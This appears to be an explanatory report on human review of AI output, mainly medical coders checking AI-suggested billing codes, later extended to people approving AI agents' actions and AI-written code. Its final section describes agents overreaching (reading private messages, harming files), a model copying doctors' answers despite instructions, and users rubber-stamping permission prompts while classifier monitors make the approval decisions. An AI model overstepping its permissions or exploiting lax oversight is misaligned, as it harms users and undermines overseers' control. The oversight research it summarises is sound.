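Medical transcriptionists went through a similar change before coders did. They used to type up doctors' dictation, but then speech-recognition software began to produce the first drafts, and many transcriptionists switched to editing them.

Transcriptionists cut speech recognition errors by about 95% in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, a study of 217 notes from two American health care organizations. The error rate was 7.4% in the software's drafts, 0.4% after a transcriptionist edited them, and 0.3% after a doctor signed them. Swedish census checkers reduced coding errors by much less, 34 to 53%.

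The editors did slightly less well on errors involving clinical information, which matter most. Such errors made up 15.8% of all errors in the drafts but 26.9% of those left after editing. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives a reduction of about 91% in clinical errors.

These results show that people can edit a machine's work well as a regular job, but they probably overstate how well coders would do. An editor can play the recording alongside the draft, which takes them through the whole document, and many speech recognition errors produce nonsensical sentences. A coder can approve a list of codes without opening most of the record, and wrong codes look as well formed as right ones.

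The study also didn't test whether the editors could still transcribe without a draft. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* (2014) reports a best average accuracy of 99.6% for human transcription and 98.5% for the software. An editor who leaves 0.4% errors is therefore about as accurate as the best unaided transcription, but the two figures come from different studies and documents.

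The error figures don't measure the editors' pay or what they thought of the work. If an employer pays by the line, a lower rate for edited lines can have the same effect as a higher throughput target. Suppose a transcriptionist typed 150 lines an hour at 10 cents a line, and the employer pays 5 cents a line for editing. The editor has to finish 300 lines an hour to earn the same $15, and earns no more for a bad draft that needs twice the work than for a good one.

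### When losing the skill might not matter

There is a reasonable case that hospitals shouldn't worry much about deskilling. Suggestions can show beginners codes they wouldn't have found, and the novices who tested MKE-Coder gained more accuracy than the senior coders. If the software handles the simple records, coders can get more practice on difficult ones that need judgment. Some will become auditors, who use their coding knowledge every day. And if software is reliably better than people at some kind of record, hospitals have little reason to pay people to stay good at it.

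The argument about beginners is the least certain. A beginner who scores higher with suggestions may have learned from them or just copied them, and the Norwegian doctors' gain didn't clearly last once the AI was removed. Beginners are more likely to learn if they code the record first and then compare their answer with the software's, but most review screens show the suggestions from the start.

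Moving to harder records should help experienced coders keep their skill, but it could hurt beginners, who have traditionally practiced on simple records. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (2026), an opinion article about doctors, lists billing among the repetitive tasks that AI could take over to free doctors for other work, but trainee coders learn from some of that repetition. Auditing can't employ every coder either, since hospitals audit only a small sample of records, and future auditors still need to learn to code first.

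Losing a skill matters little when software does the work reliably, as when it codes a routine dialysis visit correctly every time. But a hospital that keeps human review assumes that reviewers can find the software's errors, and even a modest loss of skill can undo the benefit of review. Suppose software makes 10,000 suggestions, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors and reject 2% of the right codes leave 390 errors. If their catch rate falls to 45% and their false rejection rate rises to 3%, they leave 560, more than the 500 that would remain without review.

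Hospitals need coding skill for more than review. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warns that professionals used to AI may perform worse than they did before they had it if a cyberattack or system failure takes it away. A coding department would then have to work by hand. Testing the claim that the software is "reliably better" also requires independent recoding by people who can code without it.

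### How to test for skill loss

A hospital can find out whether its coders are losing skill by giving them records to code without suggestions at regular intervals. The test needs a fixed bank of records, an independent answer key and a comparison group:

1. Choose 80 records that the hospital has already billed. Include some with details that the software tends to miss, and remove all suggestions and highlights.
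2. Have experts recode the records independently, and mark the codes on which they disagree. Update the answers when the code lists change.
3. Divide the records into four sets of 20 of similar difficulty. Use all four sets in every round, but give each coder a new set each time, so that nobody sees a record twice and no round is easier than another.
4. Test the coders before the software arrives and every six months afterward, with their usual reference books and time limits.
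5. Keep some coders working by hand over the same period. If the hospital introduces the software in stages and chooses at random who gets it first, the coders still waiting can be the comparison group.

To estimate skill loss, the hospital subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among coders who have the software. If the share of required codes that coders find falls from 85% to 79% with the software and from 84% to 83% without it, the estimated loss is five percentage points. Without the comparison group, the hospital might blame the software for the whole six-point drop, even though new coding rules or staff shortages could have caused part of it. The hospital should score surplus codes in the same way.

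Small departments will struggle to detect small losses of skill. With ten required codes per record, each coder provides 200 answers per round. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 85% to 80%, the hospital needs about 1,700 answers in each group, or nine coders. Three coders in each group would be enough to detect a drop to 75%. These figures are rough because answers from the same coder aren't independent. At Toledo's half hour per record, each round takes a coder ten hours. Several hospitals could share one bank of records and pool their results to get a large enough sample.

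A hospital where everyone already uses the software has no baseline, but it could still randomly assign half of its coders to work without suggestions one day a week and test both groups after six months. If the group with regular manual practice does better, the other coders were probably losing skill because they lacked that practice.

New coders need a separate comparison, because their scores should rise with experience whether or not the software slows their learning. The hospital could randomly assign some trainees to code by hand for their first six months and others to start with the software's suggestions, then test both groups unaided at the end of their first year. It can also use its own files to track changes in the job, by counting the hours coders spend on unaided work, the beginners it hires and the skills it asks for in job advertisements.

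A short follow-up can show whether a coder has lost knowledge or changed habits. After the test, the examiner shows the coder each passage they overlooked and asks for the code. If a coder missed the hip patient's fall but codes it correctly when shown the sentence about the ladder, they still know the rules but have stopped reading the whole record. A coder who still can't code the fall after seeing that sentence needs training.

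## How to design a review step that holds up under workload

Even skilled coders need time to spot a wrong code, and a busy department rarely has time to check every suggestion properly. Its managers can choose which suggestions coders check, when coders see them, what evidence the screen shows, and what the department measures and pays for. They can also stop requiring approval for some records. Nobody appears to have tested these choices on coders with a quota, and most of the evidence comes from other kinds of reviewers. A hospital should try a new design on part of its work and measure the share of errors coders catch before using it everywhere.

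### Choose which suggestions to check

Suppose software makes 10,000 suggestions, of which 500 are wrong, and the department has 42 hours to review them. Coders could spend 15 seconds on every suggestion, or 75 seconds on a fifth of them. Assume the quick review catches 30% of the errors in the suggestions it covers and the slower one catches 80%.

| How coders spend the 42 hours | Errors in the part they review | Errors caught |
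|---|---|---|
| Quick look at all 10,000 suggestions | 500 | 150 |
| Careful check of 2,000 chosen at random | 100 | 80 |
| Careful check of the 2,000 riskiest, if they hold 60% of the errors | 300 | 240 |
| Careful check of the 2,000 "riskiest," if the ranking is no better than chance | 100 | 80 |

If the riskiest fifth contains a share *s* of the 500 errors, careful checking catches 80% of those, or 400*s* errors. That equals the 150 caught by a quick look when *s* is 37.5%. The ranking therefore has to put almost twice as many errors in the riskiest fifth as chance would.

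The catch rates are invented, but a gap that large is plausible. In Lijo's search formula, spending five times as long on each suggestion raises the catch rate from 30% to 83%. Ranking also makes errors more common among the suggestions that coders check, at 15% instead of 5% in the good case, so coders have less reason to expect every code to be correct.

Coders sometimes reject correct codes, which strengthens the case for checking fewer. If they reject 1% of the correct codes they review, a quick check of every suggestion removes 95 correct codes, for a net gain of 55. A careful check of 2,000 suggestions removes fewer than 20 correct codes, for a net gain of 223 if the ranking is good and 61 even if it is useless. This assumes that losing a correct code is as bad as keeping a wrong one, and that careful coders reject correct codes no more often than hurried ones.

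A hospital could rank suggestions by the software's confidence score, by how often independent recoding has found errors in that type of code, or by the effect on payment. The length of the supporting text may help too. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 trained versions of a coding model that marks the words supporting each code. The models more often missed codes for which they marked only a few words. That result concerns missed codes, so it is an open question whether few marked words are also a sign of a wrong suggestion.

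Another option is to have a second AI model look for doubtful suggestions. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how well language models found security flaws in computer code when given notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. False assurances that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did little harm, and the models disputed them much more often. A model told that the record supports a pneumonia code might likewise miss an error in that code. It's probably safer to have the second model code the passage without seeing the first model's answer.

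Ranked review fails when the ranking goes wrong, because nobody looks at the other 8,000 suggestions. If the riskiest fifth holds 60% of the errors, 2.5% of the unreviewed suggestions are wrong. If a software update makes the ranking useless, that rises to 5%. Independently recoding a random sample of 400 unreviewed suggestions would find about ten errors when the ranking works and 20 when it doesn't, which is usually enough of a difference to notice. A department that ranks its suggestions needs this sample to check the ranking, even though random sampling is a poor way to catch errors.

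Ranking suggestions also doesn't help reviewers find codes that the software missed. Simple rules can flag some of the records where a missing code is likely, such as those with an injury code but no code for its cause. That rule would flag the hip patient's record, which would give a coder a reason to look for a mention of the ladder.

### Ask for the coder's answer first

If coders have to enter their own answer before seeing the suggestions, a wrong suggestion will often conflict with it, which gives them a reason to go back to the text. Researchers call this kind of step *cognitive forcing*.

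*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested different ways of showing AI suggestions to 199 online workers, who were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

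| | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion after a forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right answer on all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing steps made people follow fewer wrong AI suggestions, but their accuracy across all the meals hardly changed. Judging by the figures, they also did slightly worse on meals where the AI was right. The three forcing steps didn't differ significantly from each other, so this isn't evidence that answering first is better than a 30-second wait.

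Experts show a similar pattern. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its answer from the start, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their first answer and found the AI less useful, but they took no longer.

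Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use a language model either from the start of a case or only after giving their own answers. Doctors who used the model from the start scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. But the first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also averaged 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for the others. The time difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

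These results make sense if answering first mainly makes people rely less on the AI, which helps when the person is better than the AI at the task and hurts when the AI is better. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model alone scored at least as well as the doctors did with its help, so the doctors had little to gain from relying on it less. A coding department should therefore ask coders to answer first on codes that its software handles badly, such as rare diagnoses and the causes of injuries.

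Requiring more effort from people doesn't always protect them better from bad AI advice. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people chatted with an AI that used manipulative tactics to steer their choices. A warning at the right moment cut the share of steered recommendations they followed from 72% to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the share was 63%, not significantly lower than with no warning. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to protect people from biased AI advice about mental health emergencies. Neither task is much like coding, but both results are reasons not to assume that an extra box to fill in will make coders think more carefully.

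Asking for a full answer first takes a lot of time in coding, because the coder has to code the record by hand. The Toledo inpatient record takes 23.4 minutes with the software. Coding it by hand and then spending three minutes comparing the two lists would take 33 minutes. Doing this on every record would take more time than the software saves, but doing it on one record in ten would add only about a minute to the average. Coding those records by hand would also keep coders in practice and give the hospital a set of codes that the software hasn't influenced.

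Coders in a hurry can defeat the design by entering one obvious code to unlock the list and then accepting the rest. The hospital should log the first answers and look for any that are much shorter than the final list. It should also make sure the software finishes its suggestions before it receives the coder's answer. Everett and colleagues saw signs that their model had copied from the doctors' answers, even though it was instructed to analyze each case independently first.

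### Withhold doubtful suggestions

Software could also show only high-confidence suggestions and leave the rest of the coding to the coder. This should prevent some commission errors, because a coder can't accept a wrong code that never appears. It works only if the coder still checks whether a code is needed where the software suggests none.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 American clinicians. Each clinician read nine hospital cases and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. On the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians either to see all of an AI model's predictions or to see a message saying that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. These are the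 results for the conditions on which the model was wrong, plus a few on which it was right but the researchers withheld its prediction anyway:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment wasn't needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left untreated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. Unneeded treatment fell back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than without AI, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions.

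Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the model didn't mention a condition, clinicians may have taken that as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by two points among those who had, but the experienced group also differed in age and training. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the misses.

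A real hospital would benefit less than this, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. Software that uses confidence scores to decide what to withhold will show some wrong codes and hide many right ones. Coders may also trust the remaining suggestions more if they believe the software has removed the bad ones.

The extra misses are especially worrying in coding, where missing codes are already the hardest errors to see. A coder who sees five high-confidence suggestions and a blank may assume that the record needs only five codes. The screen could replace the blank with a required field, such as "Cause of injury: enter a code or mark as not documented." Nobody seems to have tested whether this works.

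Coders need only a little more time if the software withholds a small share of its suggestions. At the speeds in 3M's logs, withholding one suggestion in ten would add about 10% to the time coders spend on suggested codes.

### Show evidence that is quick to check

Many tools link each suggestion to the text that supports it, and newer ones can also write an explanation. These features help only if they make mistakes easier to see.

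*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. Online workers had to find the exit with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its path always went through a wall. Drawing the path on the maze led people to accept fewer wrong answers in the hardest mazes, where checking without it took a lot of work, but made no clear difference in easier ones. Writing out the same path as a list of turns ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path changed color where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

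The coding equivalent is to show enough text for the mistake to stand out. Here is how that might look for three of the hip patient's wrong suggestions:

| Suggestion | Highlight that hides the error | Text that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | "pneumonia" | "Chest X-ray clear, no pneumonia" |
| Fracture of neck of femur, side unspecified | "fracture of the neck" | "Fracture of the neck of the left femur" |
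| Prostate cancer, current | "prostate cancer" | "Prostate cancer in 2015, no recurrence" |

Software may not do this by default. The professional coders in Beckh and colleagues' data set marked only about two words at a time, and a model trained on their work will tend to do the same. One passage they marked for a history of smoking was just "in the distant past."

The best model in that study highlighted at least one correct word for about 80% of codes, but the researchers tested it only on codes that belonged on the record. The result doesn't show what the model highlights when a suggested code is wrong, which is when the reviewer most needs to see the right text.

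Evidence can also show coders which part of a code lacks support, such as "right side", so they know what to look for. *MKE-Coder* splits a code into cause, body site, disease process and symptoms, and searches for text to support each. Coders judged that almost half of its evidence fully supported the suggested code and nearly half supported it only in part.

Written explanations have a worse record. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, people followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions when it gave its reasoning in text. Highlighting had no significant effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, mostly the wrong ones, and didn't improve accuracy. People also took much longer with the most persuasive explanations, so coders who spend more time on each record aren't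 necessarily checking more.

Explanations also take time that coders need for checking. A 100-word explanation takes about 25 seconds to read. If a record has ten suggestions, reading all the explanations would take more than four minutes, not counting the time to read the record itself. A hospital is probably better off showing the source sentence instead of an explanation.

Even good source links can narrow a coder's attention to the linked passages. To counter this, the screen could also list the documents from which the software took no codes.

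### Set targets and pay that leave room for checking

A better screen won't help much if the throughput target rises to absorb all the time the software saves. The simplest remedy is to include checking time in the target. For the same Toledo record, a target of 2.25 an hour would leave half of the saved time for checking, and each coder would still complete about 12% more records than before the software arrived.

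Paying for accuracy might also help. In another of their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people one cent for each right answer in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when they were paid the higher amount. But in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, a bonus barely changed accuracy. Coding may be closer to the mazes in that someone who keeps looking will usually find the answer.

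A hospital could instead credit coders for each error they find. The danger is that they will start rejecting right codes. Suppose that a coder earns *r* for each justified correction and loses *m* for each right code rejected, and thinks there is a chance *q* that a suggestion is wrong. Rejecting it pays if *qr* is greater than (1 − *q*)*m*, which means

*q* > *m*/(*r* + *m*)

If coders earn a reward for rejecting a wrong suggestion but face no deduction for rejecting a right one, they gain on average by rejecting any suggestion that has the slightest chance of being wrong. If the reward and deduction are equal, they gain only when the suggestion is more likely wrong than right. If keeping a wrong code does twice as much harm as losing a right one, the reward should be twice the deduction, so that coders reject a suggestion when its chance of being wrong is above one-third. An independent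 coder has to confirm the corrections, or at least a random sample of them.

The reward for catching an error has to grow as real errors become rare, but a hospital can keep it smaller by planting errors in some records. In the earlier example, the reward had to reach $150 per error once only 1% of records contained one. If the hospital also plants an error in one record out of 50, about 3% of records contain one, and a reward of $50 is enough. The planted errors can then serve as an ongoing test of the reviewers.

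People will look for ways around each of these measures:

| Measure | How people can game it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Target that includes checking time | Leave the record open and do something else, or skip the check and finish early | Pay no bonus for output above the target, and judge the change by the catch rate |
| Credit for errors found | Reject right codes, or report trivial changes as corrections | Have an independent coder confirm corrections, and deduct for right codes rejected |
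| Seeded errors | Warn colleagues, or look only for the kinds of error that the hospital plants | Copy new seeds from recent real errors, and compare the results with independent recoding |
| Separate auditors | Flag debatable codes if paid per error, or go easy on coders if both report to the same manager | Pay auditors a fixed wage, give them a different manager, and have a second auditor recode some of their records |

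The auditors should also be independent of the people who run the software. Cohen, the consultancy statistician, argues in ICD10monitor that independence is the part of oversight that hospitals using autonomous coding most often lack, and that regulators will increasingly look for it. Independence matters in assisted coding too, because a manager who chose the software and is responsible for its savings has a reason not to find its mistakes.

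### Replace approval with sampled audits

For some records, coders' time is best spent independently recoding a random sample, while autonomous coding software submits the claims without a coder approving each one.

Suppose a department has 10,000 diagnostic tests to code each month, the software gets 1% of them wrong, and a 30-second approval catches 20% of those errors. The approvals take 83 hours and catch 20 errors, or one every four hours. If coders instead recoded 600 of the records at Toledo's 1 minute 43 seconds each, they would spend 17 hours and find about six errors. Fourteen more wrong records would go out each month, but the 66 hours saved would be enough for about 1,300 extra three-minute checks on inpatient records. In the earlier pay example, each check cut the chance of an uncaught error from 30% to 10%, so the extra checks would catch about 260 errors.

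The swap makes sense in only two cases. The first is where independent recoding has shown that the software is rarely wrong and where its mistakes do little harm. South Australia's routine dialysis visits are a good candidate, but not its complex admissions, where CODEXA was often wrong. The second is where review removes more right codes than wrong ones, although better reviewers might be the right answer there. A cautious hospital would first let the software code in the background while coders work as usual, and then release one type of record at a time.

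The audit has to be large enough to find a repeated mistake. Cohen warns that the usual sample of 30 or 50 charts can't detect a subtle pattern. If a flaw affects 2% of claims, a random sample of 50 will miss it 36% of the time, and a sample of 30 will miss it 55% of the time. An auditor needs about 150 records for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw even once, and one bad record might look like an accident. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, an auditor has to recode about 300 records without finding a single error.

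Cohen therefore recommends tracking all the software's output as well, including the level of service billed for office visits and the average payment weight of inpatient stays. A sudden shift in those figures can reveal a flaw that a sample would miss. But a flaw that was present from the first day doesn't cause a shift, and a code that the software has never suggested doesn't appear in the output.

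With autonomous coding, the hospital remains liable for the claims it sends, as it does with assisted coding, although its contract may let it recover money from the vendor. But the evidence about what the hospital knew changes. It can't point to a coder who signed off on each claim, as it could with per-record approval, so it has to show that it tested the software, audited enough records and acted on what it found. If it had no independent checks, it would struggle to deny reckless disregard under the False Claims Act. Once an audit has found a pattern of errors, the hospital can no longer say that it didn't know about them.

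Cohen's argument for a documented human review, that an algorithm can't be the final authority on billing, is a serious objection to dropping approval. A real audit of 600 records probably catches patterns better than 10,000 approval clicks, but it may not satisfy the law. According to Cohen, the inspector general of the American health department expects hospitals to oversee automated billing but hasn't set a formal minimum standard. A hospital should get legal advice before it relies on sampling alone, and keep a record of the text behind every code so that it can explain a claim later.

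When coders have to approve every record, managers can blame them for errors that the speed target left no time to find. Removing that requirement shifts responsibility within the hospital to the people who chose the software and decided how much to audit.

### Signs that review has become a formality

Review usually deteriorates gradually, so trends are more useful than single measurements. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes one way to track them. Readers of chest X-rays compared their judgments with an AI's at ten points over three months, with 18 images each time. A steady rise in agreement could mean that readers were starting to defer to the AI.

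A coding department could do the same with comparable sets of records and an unchanged version of the software, so that a rise in agreement couldn't come from better suggestions. But if 5% of suggestions are wrong, 18 of them contain about one error. A test that small can show a general drift toward the software, but can't show whether coders are missing more errors. It needs to be combined with other measurements:

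| Sign | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Coders approve records faster than anyone could read them | Share of approvals that take less time than reading the discharge summary, which is about two minutes for 500 words |
| Coders don't look at the evidence | Share of accepted codes for which the coder never opened the source text |
| Coders keep nearly everything, although the software is known to make mistakes | (1 − acceptance rate) ÷ AI error rate; a result below 50% means that at least half of the wrong suggestions get through |
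| Coders accept doubtful suggestions as readily as safe ones | Acceptance rate at each confidence level and for each type of code |
| Coders miss planted errors | Share of seeded errors caught, from about 60 seeds or more |
| Coders have stopped looking for missing codes | Share of deliberately hidden codes that coders add |
| Checking stops when the queue is long | Catch rate on the busiest shifts compared with the quietest |
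| Coders give token answers to unlock the suggestions | Share of first answers that contain a single code, followed by acceptance of the whole list |
| Review does as much harm as good | Wrong codes removed compared with right codes removed, according to independent recoding |
| Nobody uses the results | Number of software settings, coding rules or targets that the hospital changed in the past year because of an audit |

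## What coding implies for people who approve other AI outputs

Coders are far from the only people who approve AI output in a hurry. Programmers sign off on code that AI wrote, and people who use AI agents approve actions such as deleting a file or sending a message. What happens in coding departments suggests an argument about all of them:

- Employers reward approvers for how much they finish.
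- Checking takes time that approvers could use to finish more.
- The errors that approvers miss seldom come back to them.
- Approvers therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the volume grows.

The hourly targets, long records and small audits in coding departments are decent evidence for the premises. The conclusion is still an inference, because nobody seems to have published what share of errors coders catch at different workloads. For AI agents and AI-written code, some figures now show what people did as the volume rose.

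### Approving the actions of AI agents

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an AI agent, a language model that carries out programming tasks by itself. It can run commands and change files on the user's computer, but it was built to ask for permission first. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

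Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. Like a coder's acceptance rate, it isn't enough on its own to show that, because it also depends on how many of the requests were safe. OpenAI's AI reviewer for its Codex agent approves about 99% of the requests it gets, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents that figure as evidence that the tool is usable.

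Planted errors are better evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes, and Anthropic had a research vendor run a test with them. The vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

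This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether people catch less as the volume grows, but it has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start, in which case the drop overstates the effect of fatigue. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative that did better in the same test.

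People did much better in an experiment with fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. They saw plain-language descriptions, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad command among many routine ones. The contrast resembles the finding that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare, but the two approval tasks differ in too many ways to prove that rarity is the cause.

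Cutting the number of prompts didn't make people more careful. A second group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreach this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The group that reviewed every action let through 40%. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Some participants may also have been happy with actions that Yan counted as overreach, since nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

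People who carefully review one kind of AI output may still approve another kind without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents more.

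The argument from coding only partly applies to these cases. Most users have no quota for approvals, but they are under pressure because their own work stops until they answer the prompt. They can also suffer quickly from errors they miss, since a user who approves a bad deletion loses the file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. It seems that people can stop checking even when they have no throughput target and will suffer from the errors they miss. A long run of harmless interruptions may be enough to make them stop.

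Both companies responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. In April 2026, OpenAI released an AI reviewer called Auto-review. Codex can work freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and Auto-review decides whether to approve its requests to act outside that area. In an example based on OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of them, and the agent found a safer route for four of the other seven, so only three reached a person. In August, Anthropic made a similar "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

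### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programmers usually submit changes to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads and approves before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. Like a medical coder's target, this one counted output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers through April 2026, by which time output per person had roughly doubled.

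| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The number of pull requests that got a written comment rose to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level (3.1 × 21/39), only slightly more per reviewer than before. In He and colleagues' direct count, the typical reviewer likewise commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had time for a fixed amount of careful reading, and most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment or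 got no human review.

However, a comment doesn't always identify an error, and a careful reviewer may find nothing to comment on. The company's rough measures of quality didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. The AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people no longer looked for.

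Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*, based on two years of data from 22,000 developers, is more alarming. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, and 31% more pull requests went through without any review. Completed tasks also rose by 34%, which explains part of the increase in bugs. If both figures are per developer, bugs per task rose by about 15%. Incidents per pull request more than tripled, which greater output can't explain. But Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, and the increases could have causes other than weaker review. Both sources report that human review covers less of the code than it used to, but they differ on whether more defects get through.

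Survey evidence supports the premise that employers reward output over review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 others. Compared with before AI-assisted programming, 42% more often felt pressure to review faster, and 13% felt it less often. Nearly half (47%) said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. One reviewer said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Another had to merge three pull requests a week. Only about 9% of the people invited to the survey responded, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond.

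A randomized trial at Meta shows how extra AI output adds to review time. Meta's software proposed code fixes in response to reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviewers who could see the fixes spent 5.5% longer on each change because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen and showed them in full only to the code's author.

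Code reviewers learn about more of their misses than medical coders do, because tests fail and programs break. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described an AI-written fix that would have damaged how almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed the problem only after approving the fix. This kind of feedback ought to keep code reviewers more alert than medical coders who never learn that a claim was wrong. If thorough review still declined, as the developers reported, feedback alone probably can't make up for a lack of time.

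### Letting AI make the first check

A hospital could copy the software companies and have a second AI model check suggested codes before a coder sees them. How much this helps depends on whether the second model, the first model and the coder all miss the same errors.

Anthropic's test allows a rough check, because its classifier, the model that decides whether to block an action, judged the same dangerous commands as the human testers. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands and missed 116. The testers caught only 6 of those 116, when they would have caught about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's. Having the testers review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain may have been small because the commands the classifier missed perhaps looked harmless to people too.

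The classifier does less well on some tests. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that the switch is arguably a step backward for someone who actually checks every action. Wrong refusals do less harm than in coding, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task, whereas a hospital that wrongly rejects a code can lose it for good.

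A first check that catches every bad action can still fail if a person makes the final decision. For a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI model approved some actions itself and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users blocked 54% of those seven, no better than the people who had seen every action. They saw the same neutral descriptions as everyone else, without the model's reasons for sending them those actions.

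Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

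As a hypothetical coding example, suppose software gets 100 codes wrong, and a second model, coding the same passages without seeing the first model's answers, gets 40 of those wrong too. If the two models give the same wrong code in 60% of those 40 cases, the second model will appear to confirm 24 wrong codes. If they match in only a third of the cases, it will appear to confirm about 13. Comparing the two lists would still expose most of the errors, but a coder who saw that both models agreed would have even less reason to open the record.

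Having a different company's model check the output may help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment can't show whether a model overlooks mistakes it makes itself.

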